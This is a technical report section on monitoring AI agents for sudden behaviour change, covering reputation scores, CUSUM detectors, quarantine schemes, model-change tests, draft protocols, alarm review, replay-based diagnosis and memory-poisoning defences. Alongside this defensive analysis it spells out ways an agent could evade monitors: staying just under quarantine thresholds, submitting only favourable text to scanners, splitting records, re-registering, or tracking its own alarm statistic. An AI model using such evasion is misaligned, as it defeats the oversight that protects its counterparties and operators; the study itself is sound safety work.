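Suppose suppliers have scored the purchasing agent 1,000 times, giving 100 for each cooperative dealing and 0 for each aggressive one, and its average is 95. If it then becomes aggressive in 40% of its dealings, its average a week later is still 93.7. The ERC-8004 summary gives only whole numbers, so the change would look like a drop of a point or two.

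Another common reputation score, called beta reputation, has the same weakness. With $g$ good dealings and $b$ bad ones, it is

$$\text{score} = \frac{g+1}{g+b+2}.$$

A new agent's score starts at 0.5. After 200 good interactions it is above 0.99, and ten bad ones in a row lower it only to 0.95. CUSUM, with the threshold used earlier, would have raised an alarm at the fourth bad interaction.

The longer an agent's record, the longer a change in its behaviour can go unnoticed. If the purchasing agent changes after 1,000 dealings at its normal 5% rate of aggression, its score takes about 750 more dealings to fall below 0.8. Those dealings take almost 19 weeks, and the agent is aggressive in about 300 of them.

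The usual remedy is to discount older evidence. If the registry multiplies both $g$ and $b$ by 0.9 before adding each new dealing, $g + b$ never exceeds 10, however long the record. After 200 good dealings the score is 0.92, and ten bad ones bring it down to

$$\frac{3.5 + 1}{3.5 + 6.5 + 2} \approx 0.37.$$

But the registry discounts old dealings at the same rate, whether they were good or bad. The 200 good dealings count for no more than 10, and for only 3.5 after the ten bad ones. Another 20 good dealings would bring the agent back up to 0.85, so an agent could cheat for a week, behave well for two and look almost as reliable as before.

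A registry can keep the lifetime record to show how an agent has usually behaved, and run a separate change detector on the same reports. With ERC-8004, it wouldn't need the operator's help to do this, because the individual scores are public and the blockchain preserves their order.

### Quarantine after recent misconduct

*DART*, the reputation scheme mentioned earlier, combines a long memory with a short one. After each task it replaces an agent's reputation $\rho$ with

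$$\eta\rho + (1-\eta)\,(P - \kappa\,\Omega - \mu\,\Psi),$$

and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here $P$ measures performance on the latest task, $\Omega$ is the agent's failure rate over its whole history, and $\Psi$ is its average anomaly score over its last five tasks. The constants $\eta$, $\kappa$ and $\mu$ set how much each part counts. The decision to quarantine an agent depends on $\Psi$ alone, so a long good record can't protect it.

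The anomaly score for a task runs from 0 to 1. Failure contributes up to 0.30, poor quality and failed verification up to 0.25 each, and lateness and a poor match between the agent's skills and the task up to 0.10 each. Once $\Psi$ reaches the threshold of 0.65, the quarantine is permanent.

In the main test, 19 honest agents worked alongside three that began to corrupt their output at round 30 of 150.

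| Share of output corrupted | Round of quarantine | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 32 | 2 rounds |
| 70% | 41 | 11 rounds |
| 60% | 50 | 20 rounds |

The system quarantined none of the honest agents. The task success rate fell from 100% to 87.6% during the attack and recovered to 99.8% afterwards.

The agents that misbehaved only some of the time lasted longer because their honest work lowered their five-task average. They corrupted tasks at random, so eventually enough corrupted tasks fell close together to push the average over the threshold. A more careful agent could corrupt exactly three tasks in every five. Even if each of those received the maximum score of 1, its average would stay close to 0.6, and the system would never quarantine it. *DART* acknowledges that an attacker who knew the rules could stay below the threshold, and leaves tests of such attackers to future work.

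A separate simulation varied the window and the threshold. Detection took an average of 6.1 rounds with a window of three tasks and 48 with a window of 20. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut the delay to 7.3 rounds but led to a false quarantine rate of 13.2%. Thresholds of 0.55 and above eliminated false quarantines, with delays of up to 15.7 rounds.

Most proposals offer less evidence than these error rates, but the rates apply to work that a program can check, such as a database query with a known answer. An agent that lied to suppliers wouldn't raise its anomaly score as long as the right parts arrived on time. The fastest detection is also a weaker test of a trusted agent turning bad than it looks, because the agent that corrupted everything had a reputation of 0.50 when the attack began, the neutral value at which the honest agents had started.

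### Testing an agent again

A registry receives reports about an agent only after the agent has harmed someone. It can also send the agent test questions at regular intervals, which might reveal a change before any peer reports one.

One kind of test looks for a change in the model behind the agent. Providers sometimes change models without announcing it, and faults can go unnoticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

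Their method, B3IT, needs only the first token of each answer, which is usually a word or part of one. A language model gives every possible next token a score and then picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature, $\tau$, controls how strongly it favours them. If only two tokens are in contention and the first leads by $\Delta$, the model picks the first with probability

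$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\tau}}.$$

Suppose $\tau = 0.01$. If the two are tied, the model picks each half the time. A tiny change that puts the first ahead by 0.02 raises its share to 88%. If the first had led by 1 from the start, the model would have picked it practically every time before and after the change, so a tester would have seen no difference. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect from prompts with one clear winner and extremely easy to detect from nearly all prompts with a tie.

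"Border inputs" are prompts with a tie between possible answers. To find them, B3IT sends random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services tested. B3IT then records how often each answer occurs and later repeats the prompts to see whether those frequencies have changed.

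Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 live endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models, covering 78 models from 34 providers. On models they had altered themselves, it was about as accurate as methods that need the model's token probabilities, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best method that uses only the output. A registry could afford to run a test like this often.

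A positive result shows that something has changed, but not whether the agent will treat its peers differently, because new chips or a compressed version of the same model can also alter the answers. A negative result is no more informative about conduct, since new orders or altered memory can make an agent aggressive while its model stays the same.

Testing the whole agent instead of the bare model would also cover its instructions and memory. But if the agent adds recent memories to every prompt, each new memory could change the output on a border input, so the test might raise an alarm almost every time for an agent that learns. The test also requires control over the temperature, which an agent's public interface may not offer.

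AgentTrust, an open-source tool, tests what an agent does. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes how it reads an agent's declaration of its skills and generates three kinds of question. For an agent that looks up current weather, it might ask for:

- The weather in Paris, which the agent should answer.
- A meeting tomorrow at 2 pm, which it should refuse to schedule.
- The amount of snow that fell on Boston last winter, which sounds like a weather question but falls outside the declared skill.

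A language model rates each reply from 0 to 1. If the tester has access to the agent's logs, AgentTrust also checks which tools the agent used. This can reveal that an agent used an undeclared tool before politely refusing a request. A single use of an undeclared tool reduces the agent's entire trust score to zero. Using a declared tool on a request the agent should have refused halves its score for that question. An agent that answers from memory when it should have looked up the weather gets zero for that answer.

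Red Hat says violations cluster around the near misses, but its post gives no figures. Red Hat does acknowledge that the judge may share the tested agent's weaknesses, and that if an agent has dozens of tools, the questions may never prompt it to use some of the legitimate ones.

For the purchasing agent, the main limitation is that each test is a single message. Threats often follow a refusal, and the test ends before a supplier can refuse anything. Bargaining is also one of the agent's declared skills, so it can lie about a rival's quote without using a forbidden tool or answering a forbidden question. A registry could address this by playing a supplier in the same scripted negotiation every month, rejecting the agent's first two offers and labelling what it does next. The agent might still behave better in the test than in real dealings if it recognised the script.

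### Two drafts for continuous monitoring

AEBA and NBTP would monitor agents continuously rather than test them now and then. Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, frames the question as whether an agent is "currently acting like itself".

Both proposals are internet-drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Each has a single author, and neither is a standard. Internet-drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. NBTP is due to expire on 6 October 2026 and AEBA on 17 October 2026.

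| | AEBA | NBTP |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A signed log from the system that runs the agent | Independent scans of text that the agent submits |
| Measurements | Rate and mix of actions, variety of tools, cost, payment recipients, working hours | Incoherence, hallucination and "alignment friction" |
| Normal behaviour | The last 24 hours, the last 90 days and a group of similar agents | The agent's own usual pattern |
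| Signs of sudden change | An abrupt shift with no signed notice of an update | A high deviation in a scan, or silence |
| Sanction | Revocation by a trust registry | Quarantine when the trust score falls below 0.4 |

AEBA's most useful idea for this problem is that an owner who installs a new model has to log the change in a signed notice. An observer can then separate announced changes from unexplained ones. A hijacking would produce a shift without a notice. The new behaviour may still be unacceptable even if the owner announced the change.

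Comparing the two time windows helps detect slow change. A significant difference between the last 24 hours and the last 90 days is a warning, even if no single day stood out from the one before. But the purchasing agent has only about six dealings in 24 hours. AEBA can use such a short window because it counts every logged action, and an agent may take hundreds of those in a day.

AEBA's standard measurements don't cover what an agent says to its peers, so the purchasing agent's jump in aggression might not affect them. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA can't detect harmful behaviour that always stays within the baseline.

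NBTP does examine text, using scanners that rate it from 0 to 1 on each of the three measurements. $M$ is the highest of the three ratings. If $M$ is at least 0.3, the agent's trust score is multiplied by $1 - 0.4M$. Two scans with the worst possible rating would take an agent from a perfect score of 1 to 0.36, and so into quarantine, no matter how long its good record was.

The score also decays whenever no new scan arrives:

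$$T(t) = T(t_0)\,e^{-\lambda(t - t_0)}.$$

At the default rate of $\lambda = 0.001$ per second, a perfect score falls below 0.7 in about six minutes, which moves the agent from "trusted" to "suspect", and below 0.4, the threshold for quarantine, in about 15 minutes. Even at the slowest permitted rate, it reaches that threshold in two and a half hours. An agent with 40 dealings a week would therefore need scans day and night, and most low scores would probably reflect missed scans rather than bad conduct.

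A more serious weakness is that the agent chooses which text to submit, so it could send its polite messages to the scanners and leave out its threats. Pelto requires a small computation for every scan and rejects very repetitive text. This makes it harder to flood the scanners with noise, but an agent can still submit only the messages that make it look best.

AEBA is harder to cheat this way because each entry in its log has a number and a digest of the previous entry, so deleting one leaves a visible gap. But the owner may control the system that writes the log, and could keep an action from being recorded in the first place.

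Pelto's NBTP draft doesn't define good or bad behaviour. An operator without a tested baseline must disclose that, present scores as signs of risk, and never revoke an agent on scores alone. This is sensible, but the protocol also automatically quarantines agents whose scores fall below 0.4, and the draft gives no data on how often this would happen to agents that had done nothing wrong.

### New identities and old ones

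Sanctions only work if an agent can't escape its record. Under the discounted formula above, the agent that cheated ten times has a score of 0.37, but it can raise this to 0.5 by registering again as a newcomer. A registry could start newcomers at zero instead, but honest newcomers would then struggle to find anyone willing to deal with them.

Ethereum warns that fake identities can inflate an agent's reputation under ERC-8004 despite the signed permissions, because an owner can create both an agent and the clients that rate it highly. It suggests counting only scores from trusted reviewers, but someone has to decide which reviewers to trust.

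NBTP puts newcomers on probation. They start with a trust score of 0.5, or 0.65 with proof that a person stands behind them, and lose trust twice as fast as others. To end the probation, an agent has to send signs of life for at least two hours, pass three rounds of challenges and be scanned by three different scanners. This would hinder someone who wanted thousands of identities at once, but the two-hour wait would do little to deter a single agent that had profited from months of cheating from starting again under a new identity.

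AEBA looks for many new identities from the same keyholder, but an attacker can spread them over several keys. *DART* requires agents to leave a deposit when they register, so each new identity ties up money.

The agent behind an old identity can also change. Owners can transfer ERC-8004 tokens, so someone could buy an identity with 1,000 good dealings and use it for an aggressive agent. The transfer is public, so a registry could treat it as a possible change point and show the scores from before and after it separately. If the owner keeps the token and replaces the model, no transfer takes place. Pelto admits that an agent could pass NBTP's entry test with one model and then work with another. Frequent scans would only limit how long the swap stayed hidden.

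### Private and divided records

The records that make detection possible also reveal a lot about a business. Each ERC-8004 score carries the client's blockchain address, and nobody can erase it. A competitor who matched addresses to companies could work out which suppliers the purchasing agent deals with and how often. AEBA's sample log entry contains the amount of a payment and a coded name for its recipient. NBTP's scanners read the submitted text, and Pelto forbids their operators to share it or keep it longer than the measurement requires.

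Suppliers could share less with a registry. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. Similarly, suppliers could send only the labels "cooperative" and "aggressive", which are all that CUSUM needs. But nobody at the registry could then check a disputed report or regrade old dealings after a change of judge.

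An agent's records can also be split across blockchains. Under ERC-8004, each blockchain is meant to have one set of registries, and an agent can register on several. If the purchasing agent split its 40 dealings a week evenly among four blockchains, each would record only ten. Detecting the jump to 40% would then take more than eight days instead of two. The agent could also mistreat its peers on one blockchain and keep a clean record on the others. Its description file can list its other registrations, but a dishonest owner could leave some out.

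Companies' private logs are divided in the same way. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute wrote their analysis for Australia's industry department, which published it in August 2026 without adopting it as policy. They point out that when agents from different organisations interact, each organisation keeps its own records, and investigators may be unable to join them. They recommend a shared system of identities, a log that reveals tampering, and signed records from each participant. Signing commits an organisation to the accuracy of its records but doesn't prove that the recorded actions took place. They also recommend shared monitoring, because a single company might not see a pattern that spans many companies.

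These measures need an agreement that binds everyone involved. The open internet has no such agreement, and Reid and colleagues are sceptical about reputation there. Evidence from an agent's behaviour builds up only over many interactions, and a hostile agent can easily manipulate it. If agents supply the reports behind a shared score, they can inflate one another's scores, and no operator is accountable for the result. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile, however cooperative it seems at first, and to limit what they risk when dealing with it.

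## From an alarm to a cause and a response

Even when the damage an agent can do is limited, someone still has to decide how to respond when a detector raises an alarm about it. An alarm means only that a statistic has crossed a threshold. The agent may not have changed, or may have changed for a harmless reason, so they have to investigate before acting. A registry may have far more alarms than it can investigate.

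### How many alarms to expect

Suppose a registry runs CUSUM on 10,000 agents, each with 100 dealings a day. The threshold used earlier, ln 1000, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 dealings between false alarms on each agent. With a million dealings a day across all agents, the registry could get up to 1,000 false alarms a day. Reviewing that many at 15 minutes each would take about 31 people working full time. The true number of false alarms may be lower. If every agent is aggressive in exactly 5% of its dealings, a false alarm occurs about once every 7,000 dealings, or about 140 times a day.

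Raising the threshold to ln 1,000,000 cuts false alarms to an average of at most one a day. The drawback is small. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average gain of 0.556 per dealing, so doubling the threshold raises the delay from about 12 dealings to 25. For an agent with 100 dealings a day, the extra 13 take about three hours, during which it commits about five more aggressive acts. No detector can do much better when false alarms are rare, according to Halme and Koivunen's *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026).

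A supplier that monitors only the purchasing agent should keep the lower threshold. With four dealings a week, it would get a false alarm less than once in four years, while the higher threshold would delay detection by another three weeks.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how often agents really change. If one of the 10,000 agents turns aggressive each day, the lower threshold could produce 1,000 false alarms for each correct alarm, and the higher threshold could produce one. If only one agent turns aggressive each month, even the higher threshold could produce 30 false alarms for each correct alarm.

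No threshold can guarantee that most alarms will be correct. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if no agent ever changes, every alarm is false, and a detector with a finite average time between false alarms will eventually raise one. A registry that reports at the first alarm would then be wrong every time. They propose limiting the expected share of alarms that are false, with a limit that grows in proportion to how long the registry expects to monitor before it reports.

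Suppose the registry wants that share to be at most 10% in any report it issues within an expected 30 days, or 3,000 dealings per agent. If only one agent changes, the registry would need evidence of 300 million to one, which takes about 35 dealings to build up after a jump to 40%. If 100 agents change together, the evidence for each change supports the others, so the registry needs only three million to one per agent, which takes about 27 dealings. The guarantee requires each agent's detector to remain valid given what has happened to all the others, so it could fail if a rise in steel prices made every agent bargain harder.

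### Reviewing what the detector flags

Behaviour that an alarm correctly identifies as unusual may still be legitimate work. The data company Snowflake reviewed 610 sessions of its employees' AI agents that its detector had flagged.

| Reviewers' decision | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

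Only 3.4% were confirmed, and the share would be 8% even if all 28 unresolved cases turned out to be real. Much of the authorised work, such as security reviews and permission checks, resembled an attack. Reviewers could tell authorised work from attacks by reading the original request, the evidence of authorisation and the outcome, but the detector's confidence was a poor guide.

Snowflake's detector looks for dangerous activity, mainly people using agents for cyber misuse, and doesn't compare an agent with its own history, so the 3.4% doesn't estimate how often a change detector would be right. Snowflake also warns that the figure doesn't measure accuracy in production, partly because the detector itself selected the sessions. But a change detector would probably have the same problem with false alarms, because an agent that starts an unfamiliar but authorised task can look very different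 from its past.

Google is automating part of the review with Agent Anomaly Detection, which was in private preview in September 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical and small machine-learning models first scan all sessions for outliers. A language model then reads the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation. Another layer can examine individual tool calls.

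Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Nothing fails or breaks an explicit rule, but the number of repeated calls makes the session an outlier. The language model classifies this as systematic copying of the catalogue, rates the finding critical with a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the tool for that user. Google's overview gives no error rates, so it's unclear whether 95% of such findings are right.

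A second stage helps, but it may not be enough. If it dismissed 95% of 1,000 daily false alarms and kept 90% of correct ones, a registry with one real change a day would still have about 56 false alarms for each correct one. The second stage also can't catch changes that the first stage misses. If the first stage mainly measures call volumes and repetition, the purchasing agent could start lying about rival quotes without its behaviour ever being sent to the language model for review.

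*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find such misses when review capacity is limited. The system inspects customer-service agents at the delivery company Meituan. It reviews the most suspicious conversations, some close to the threshold, and a sample of rare or apparently harmless ones. That sample can reveal kinds of failure that the screening model doesn't detect. The system hides the agent's version from the reviewing models, so their verdicts can't rest on an assumption that a new version is at fault. Unresolved cases remain "inconclusive" and count as neither failures nor passes.

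### Separating the causes

Once a reviewer has confirmed that the purchasing agent is more aggressive, the seven causes listed at the start of the report are all still possible. Each should leave different evidence.

| Cause | Where to look | When the aggression should stop |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Version records, other agents using the model | With the old model |
| New instructions | A dated record of instructions | With the old instructions |
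| Altered memory | Earlier copies of the memory | With an earlier copy restored |
| Hijacking through input | Messages and web pages the agent read | Without the planted text |
| Hidden trigger | Something the aggressive dealings share | Without the trigger |
| Learned tactic | Records of lies that paid off, or training logs | Without those records or that training |
| Hostile suppliers | What suppliers did before each aggressive act | With suppliers' earlier messages |

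Jiang and colleagues add two explanations that don't involve the agent's conduct: the judge may have made a mistake, or a technical fault may have corrupted the record. They also warn that a change that coincides with a failure didn't necessarily cause it.

Version records have to cover more than the model. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, introduced a caching bug on 26 March, and added an instruction to be less wordy on 16 April. None of these changed the model. Anthropic says each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that was at first hard to distinguish from normal variation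 in feedback.

Anthropic's internal tests missed all three problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds, that the bug appeared only in stale sessions, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. An outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. The post-mortem doesn't confirm all her claims, but her case suggests that analysing an agent's own logs can reveal a change that its provider's tests miss. Dating the three causes required Anthropic's release records.

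Memory and the other party's conduct are particularly hard to separate, because an agent's memory includes what others did to it. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play repeated games with between 0 and 80 earlier rounds visible. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. Liu and colleagues suggest that one stray defection provokes retaliation, which stays in view for many rounds and provokes more.

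To test whether the memory's content was responsible, the researchers kept the prompt the same length but replaced the visible history with invented cooperative records, which restored much of the cooperation. Longer memory isn't always harmful, since 10 of the 28 combinations of model and game stayed at least 95% cooperative throughout. The experiment compared separate runs with different memory limits, so it doesn't show that a working agent would suddenly turn aggressive as its history grew. But an investigator who finds records of hostile suppliers in the purchasing agent's memory should check whether those suppliers are still hostile.

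An instruction can also affect an agent after it is withdrawn. If the owner orders the agent to cut costs by any means and later withdraws the order, the agent's memory may still contain records of threats that worked. *Layered Mutability* discusses this possibility, but its 2026 pilot study couldn't confirm it because no test both restored the old instructions and cleared the memory. An investigator needs that combination to tell whether the remaining aggression comes from memory.

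### Replaying the same situation

Logs can show that two things happened together, but replaying a situation with one thing changed can test whether one caused the other. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that any claim about what in an agent's history caused its behaviour needs evidence from such a replay. They recommend saving the full state of the agent and its environment, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting the agent continue.

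The purchasing agent's owner could save 20 ordinary negotiations from before the alarm, each at the point where the agent must reply, and run each one with every combination of old or new model, old or new instructions, and old or new memory. The eight combinations would produce 160 replies. Suppose the owner blames a combination if at least five of its 20 replies are aggressive. A combination that produces aggressive replies 5% of the time would reach five in only about one in 400 tests, while one that produces them 40% of the time would do so in about 95% of tests.

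Testing all eight combinations matters because the new model might be aggressive only under the new instructions. If no combination produces aggressive behaviour, the cause may be what suppliers now write, or a trigger that the old negotiations don't contain.

A replay can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies departed from the original run in nine of the 24 states with a 5% failure rate, and in 20 with a 20% rate. Copies of the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers. When they did, the differences disappeared.

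The final results were the same in every case, so the practical effect of such errors is unclear. Still, an investigator should first replay the situation with nothing changed and compare the replay with the original run. If a hosted model makes exact repetition impossible, the investigator has to compare rates over many replays instead.

Replay can also locate the decisive step in a single failed run. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, reruns everything after it, and counts the step as a cause if any of several proposed corrections leads to success. Trying more corrections can therefore make more steps look like causes. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead reruns a step many times and measures how much the range of outcomes shifts. These methods could help explain one invented quote, but explaining a rise from 5% to 40% requires comparing many dealings.

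### Tracing a change to one memory

If restoring an earlier copy of the memory stops the aggression, the owner still has to find the record responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but contains an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the memory with the address prevents the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

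DriftGuard learns to recognise such memories from replays:

1. It restores the agent to the moment before an action and lets it continue with its memories unchanged.
2. For each retrieved memory, a language model removes any suspected harmful instruction but keeps the useful facts. The agent then continues from the same point.
3. It records whether the next action changed, whether a successful attack failed, whether a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task succeeded.
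4. It repeats each comparison three times and takes the majority result.
5. It trains a smaller language model to predict these results before the agent acts, so that no replay is needed in live use.

In live use, DriftGuard rewrites any memory whose highest predicted risk reaches a threshold. In one test with dormant planted memories, rewriting them reduced the attack success rate from 77.4% to 3.3% and raised the share of completed tasks from 11.5% to 56.1%. DriftGuard added 1.52 seconds per task, and replaying every memory directly took about 20 times as long.

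Identifying the responsible memory is harder than these results suggest. On the most difficult benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, about 4% of retrieved memories caused drift. DriftGuard caught 55% of them at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the others, so only about one flagged memory in five would be a real cause. That error rate may be acceptable when the response is a careful rewrite, but a flag would be weak evidence for blaming whoever supplied the memory.

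Direct replay is practical for an owner investigating one alarm, since four memories and three repetitions take about 15 runs. But Pan and colleagues change only one memory at a time, so their replays can miss records that are harmful only in combination. They also trained and tested DriftGuard on planted or misleading memories. The purchasing agent might have an accurate record that inventing a quote saved 8%, and it's unclear whether DriftGuard would treat that record as a problem.

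### Choosing a response

An investigation takes time, and an agent that has really turned aggressive does harm in the meantime. Responses differ in how much of that harm they stop and how much disruption they cause if the alarm is false.

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Harm that continues if it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | Reviewers' time | All of it |
| Ask the owner | A delay and the owner's time | All of it until the owner acts |
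| Limit permissions | Some delayed or lost deals | Whatever the limits still allow |
| Suspend | All the agent's business | None from this identity |

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent has harmfully changed. Moving to a stricter response is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{c}{c+h},$$

where $c$ is the additional cost if the alarm is false and $h$ the additional harm prevented if it is correct. Suppose an aggressive agent does \$3,000 of harm a day. Limiting its permissions prevents \$2,000 of that and costs an innocent owner \$100, while suspending it prevents all \$3,000 and costs an innocent owner \$1,000. Limits are then worthwhile above a probability of about 5%, but suspension is better than limits only above about 47%. If only 3.4% of alarms were correct, as in Snowflake's review, neither would be justified until someone had gathered more evidence.

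Asking the owner takes little effort and may settle the matter at once if the owner can produce a record of an upgrade. But the owner may have ordered the aggression, so the answer needs checking. A supplier can also protect itself by asking for payment in advance or confirming a claim in writing. Responding with hostility would be riskier, because if the alarm was false, it might provoke the aggression the supplier feared.

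*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends pausing a suspect agent's ability to act, letting it only simulate actions, or requiring human approval. The operator should revoke short-lived credentials but preserve the session for investigators. The purchasing agent, for example, could keep requesting quotes while a person approves each message that mentions a rival's price.

*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which proposes five levels of response for military agents, requires a system outside the agent to enforce the limits, because the agent could otherwise reason its way around them. *RATION* (2026) gives the agent more control over the response. It blocks any tool call that breaks an explicit rule, but if a call only exceeds a behavioural threshold, it holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider. It then raises that threshold by half to avoid constant interruptions.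 After five interventions, the threshold is 7.6 times its original value, so an agent that persists faces looser and looser limits.

Stopping the harm doesn't remove its cause. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes blocking a harmful output from repairing the memory or skill that caused it. If the agent has already copied a bad memory into a summary or a working rule, deleting the original leaves the copy in place.

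### Appeal and reinstatement

Because many alarms are false, an owner needs a way to challenge the response. At Snowflake, reviewers must give a reason for every decision, and nobody can erase it later. Snowflake treats a detector's finding as "an input to investigation, not a conclusion" about misconduct. A registry could tell the owner which dealings led to the alarm and have a second reviewer examine them without seeing the first verdict. Suppliers may then have to disclose messages they would prefer to keep private.

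The conditions for lifting a restriction can depend on how serious the restriction is. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, lets users lift some restrictions by passing a challenge. Others remain until the security team decides to lift them, possibly after interviewing the user and their manager. For an agent, the equivalent of a challenge might be to replay the negotiations it handled badly.

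A suspended agent has no dealings, so it can't show that its behaviour has returned to normal. The registry could first let it resume small dealings with human approval. If the agent is back at its normal 5% rate, it takes about 14 dealings on average to build up evidence of 100 to 1 against a continuing 40% rate. The reviewer should label what the agent proposed, because otherwise the record would reflect the approver's decisions. Fourteen good dealings also wouldn't rule out a hidden trigger or an agent that behaves well only to regain its freedom, so reinstatement should depend on finding and repairing the cause where possible.

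If the investigation finds that the change was harmless, the registry should lift the restriction and also correct the baseline. Otherwise, an agent whose legitimate rate has risen to 10% would set off the lower-threshold detector about every 450 dealings. At 100 dealings a day, its owner would have to appeal again within a week.

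## What a formal definition of the anomaly would have to specify

That owner would have to keep appealing because nobody had decided beforehand that a rate of 10% was acceptable. A formal definition of the anomaly would settle such questions before monitoring starts. Without one, nobody can measure a detector's error rate, because it isn't clear which alarms are errors.

The definition has to specify the observations, normal behaviour, permitted changes, harmful changes, error limits, the agent's possible reactions, and which agent to name. The numbers below are one way to fill it in for a registry that monitors the purchasing agent.

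### Observations and normal behaviour

If $H_t$ is everything that happens in dealing $t$, an observer has only

$$Y_t = g(H_t),$$

where $g$ is the rule that selects and labels the evidence. For the registry, $Y_t = (c_t, x_t)$. The context $c_t$ records whether the supplier delivered on time, and $x_t$ is 1 if the agent was aggressive and 0 if it was cooperative. A supplier has the same two entries, but only for its own tenth of the dealings. The judge that assigns the labels is part of $g$, so the definition has to specify it too.

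*TraceAegis* (2025), a system for detecting abnormal agent behaviour, specifies what it observes: the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls. A network gateway can record these without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. But *TraceAegis* defines anomaly detection only as a function that labels each sequence of actions "Normal" or "Abnormal", without specifying which sequences should get which label.

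Normal behaviour is a probability for each label in each context, $f_0(x_t \mid c_t)$. Suppose the purchasing agent has been aggressive in 2% of dealings with punctual suppliers and 17% of dealings with late ones. If these estimates come from 800 punctual deliveries and 200 late ones, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 3% for punctual suppliers and from about 12% to 23% for late ones.

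### Permitted and harmful changes

The permitted changes are a set of new behaviours that should not count as anomalies:

$$\mathcal{P} = \{f : f(1 \mid \text{punctual}) \leq 0.05,\ \ f(1 \mid \text{late}) \leq 0.20\}.$$

The agent may learn, get new orders or move to a new model, as long as it stays within both limits. The share of late deliveries may change freely, so if a port strike delayed every delivery, the agent's overall rate of aggression could rise from 5% to 20% without counting as an anomaly. The limits should depend on the agent's history. If an agent had been aggressive in 0.5% of its dealings with punctual suppliers, a limit of 5% would permit a tenfold rise.

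The harmful changes form another set, with a minimum size:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \{f : f(1 \mid \text{punctual}) \geq 0.40,\ \ f(1 \mid \text{late}) \geq 0.40\}.$$

Some changes fall in a gap between the two sets, such as a rise to 10% with punctual suppliers. Gauthier and colleagues explain that their equilibrium test needs a similar gap because it might never reliably detect a departure if even the smallest ones counted. Telling a rate of 20% from one of 21%, with a 5% chance of each kind of error, takes about 17,600 dealings, or more than eight years of the purchasing agent's business. Telling 20% from 40% takes about 54 dealings. An alarm about a change that falls in the gap is neither right nor wrong, so a person has to judge it.

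The definition also needs a time limit so that it covers only sudden changes. It could require that the agent move from permitted to harmful behaviour within 40 dealings, or about a week.

### Error limits

Let $N$ be the dealing at which the alarm sounds and $\nu$ the last one before the change. The registry could require

$$\mathbb{E}_f[N] \geq 10{,}000 \ \text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{P}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_f[N - \nu] \leq d \ \text{ for every } f \in \mathcal{Q},$$

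where the delay is Lorden's worst-case average. The first condition allows one false alarm about every five years, on average. The achievable value of $d$ depends on the choices already made.

With the limits in $\mathcal{P}$, an aggressive dealing multiplies the evidence by 8 if the supplier was punctual and by 2 if it was late. A cooperative dealing multiplies it by 0.63 if the supplier was punctual and by 0.75 if it was late. CUSUM with an alarm threshold of 10,000 meets the false-alarm condition for every permitted change. It detects a jump to 40% aggressive dealings in about 20 dealings if a fifth of deliveries are late, but detection takes more than 80 if all of them are.

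A registry without delivery records couldn't tell whether suppliers had been late, so it would have to allow a rate of 20% throughout and would always need more than 80 dealings to detect a change. Delivery records make detection about four times as fast under ordinary conditions, even though they contain nothing about aggression.

### An agent that reacts to monitoring

The definition also has to state what information the agent may have about the detector. If the purchasing agent can compute its own CUSUM total, it can behave well whenever the total nears the threshold. It could then be aggressive in about 18% of its dealings with punctual suppliers, more than three times the permitted rate, indefinitely and without ever setting off the alarm.

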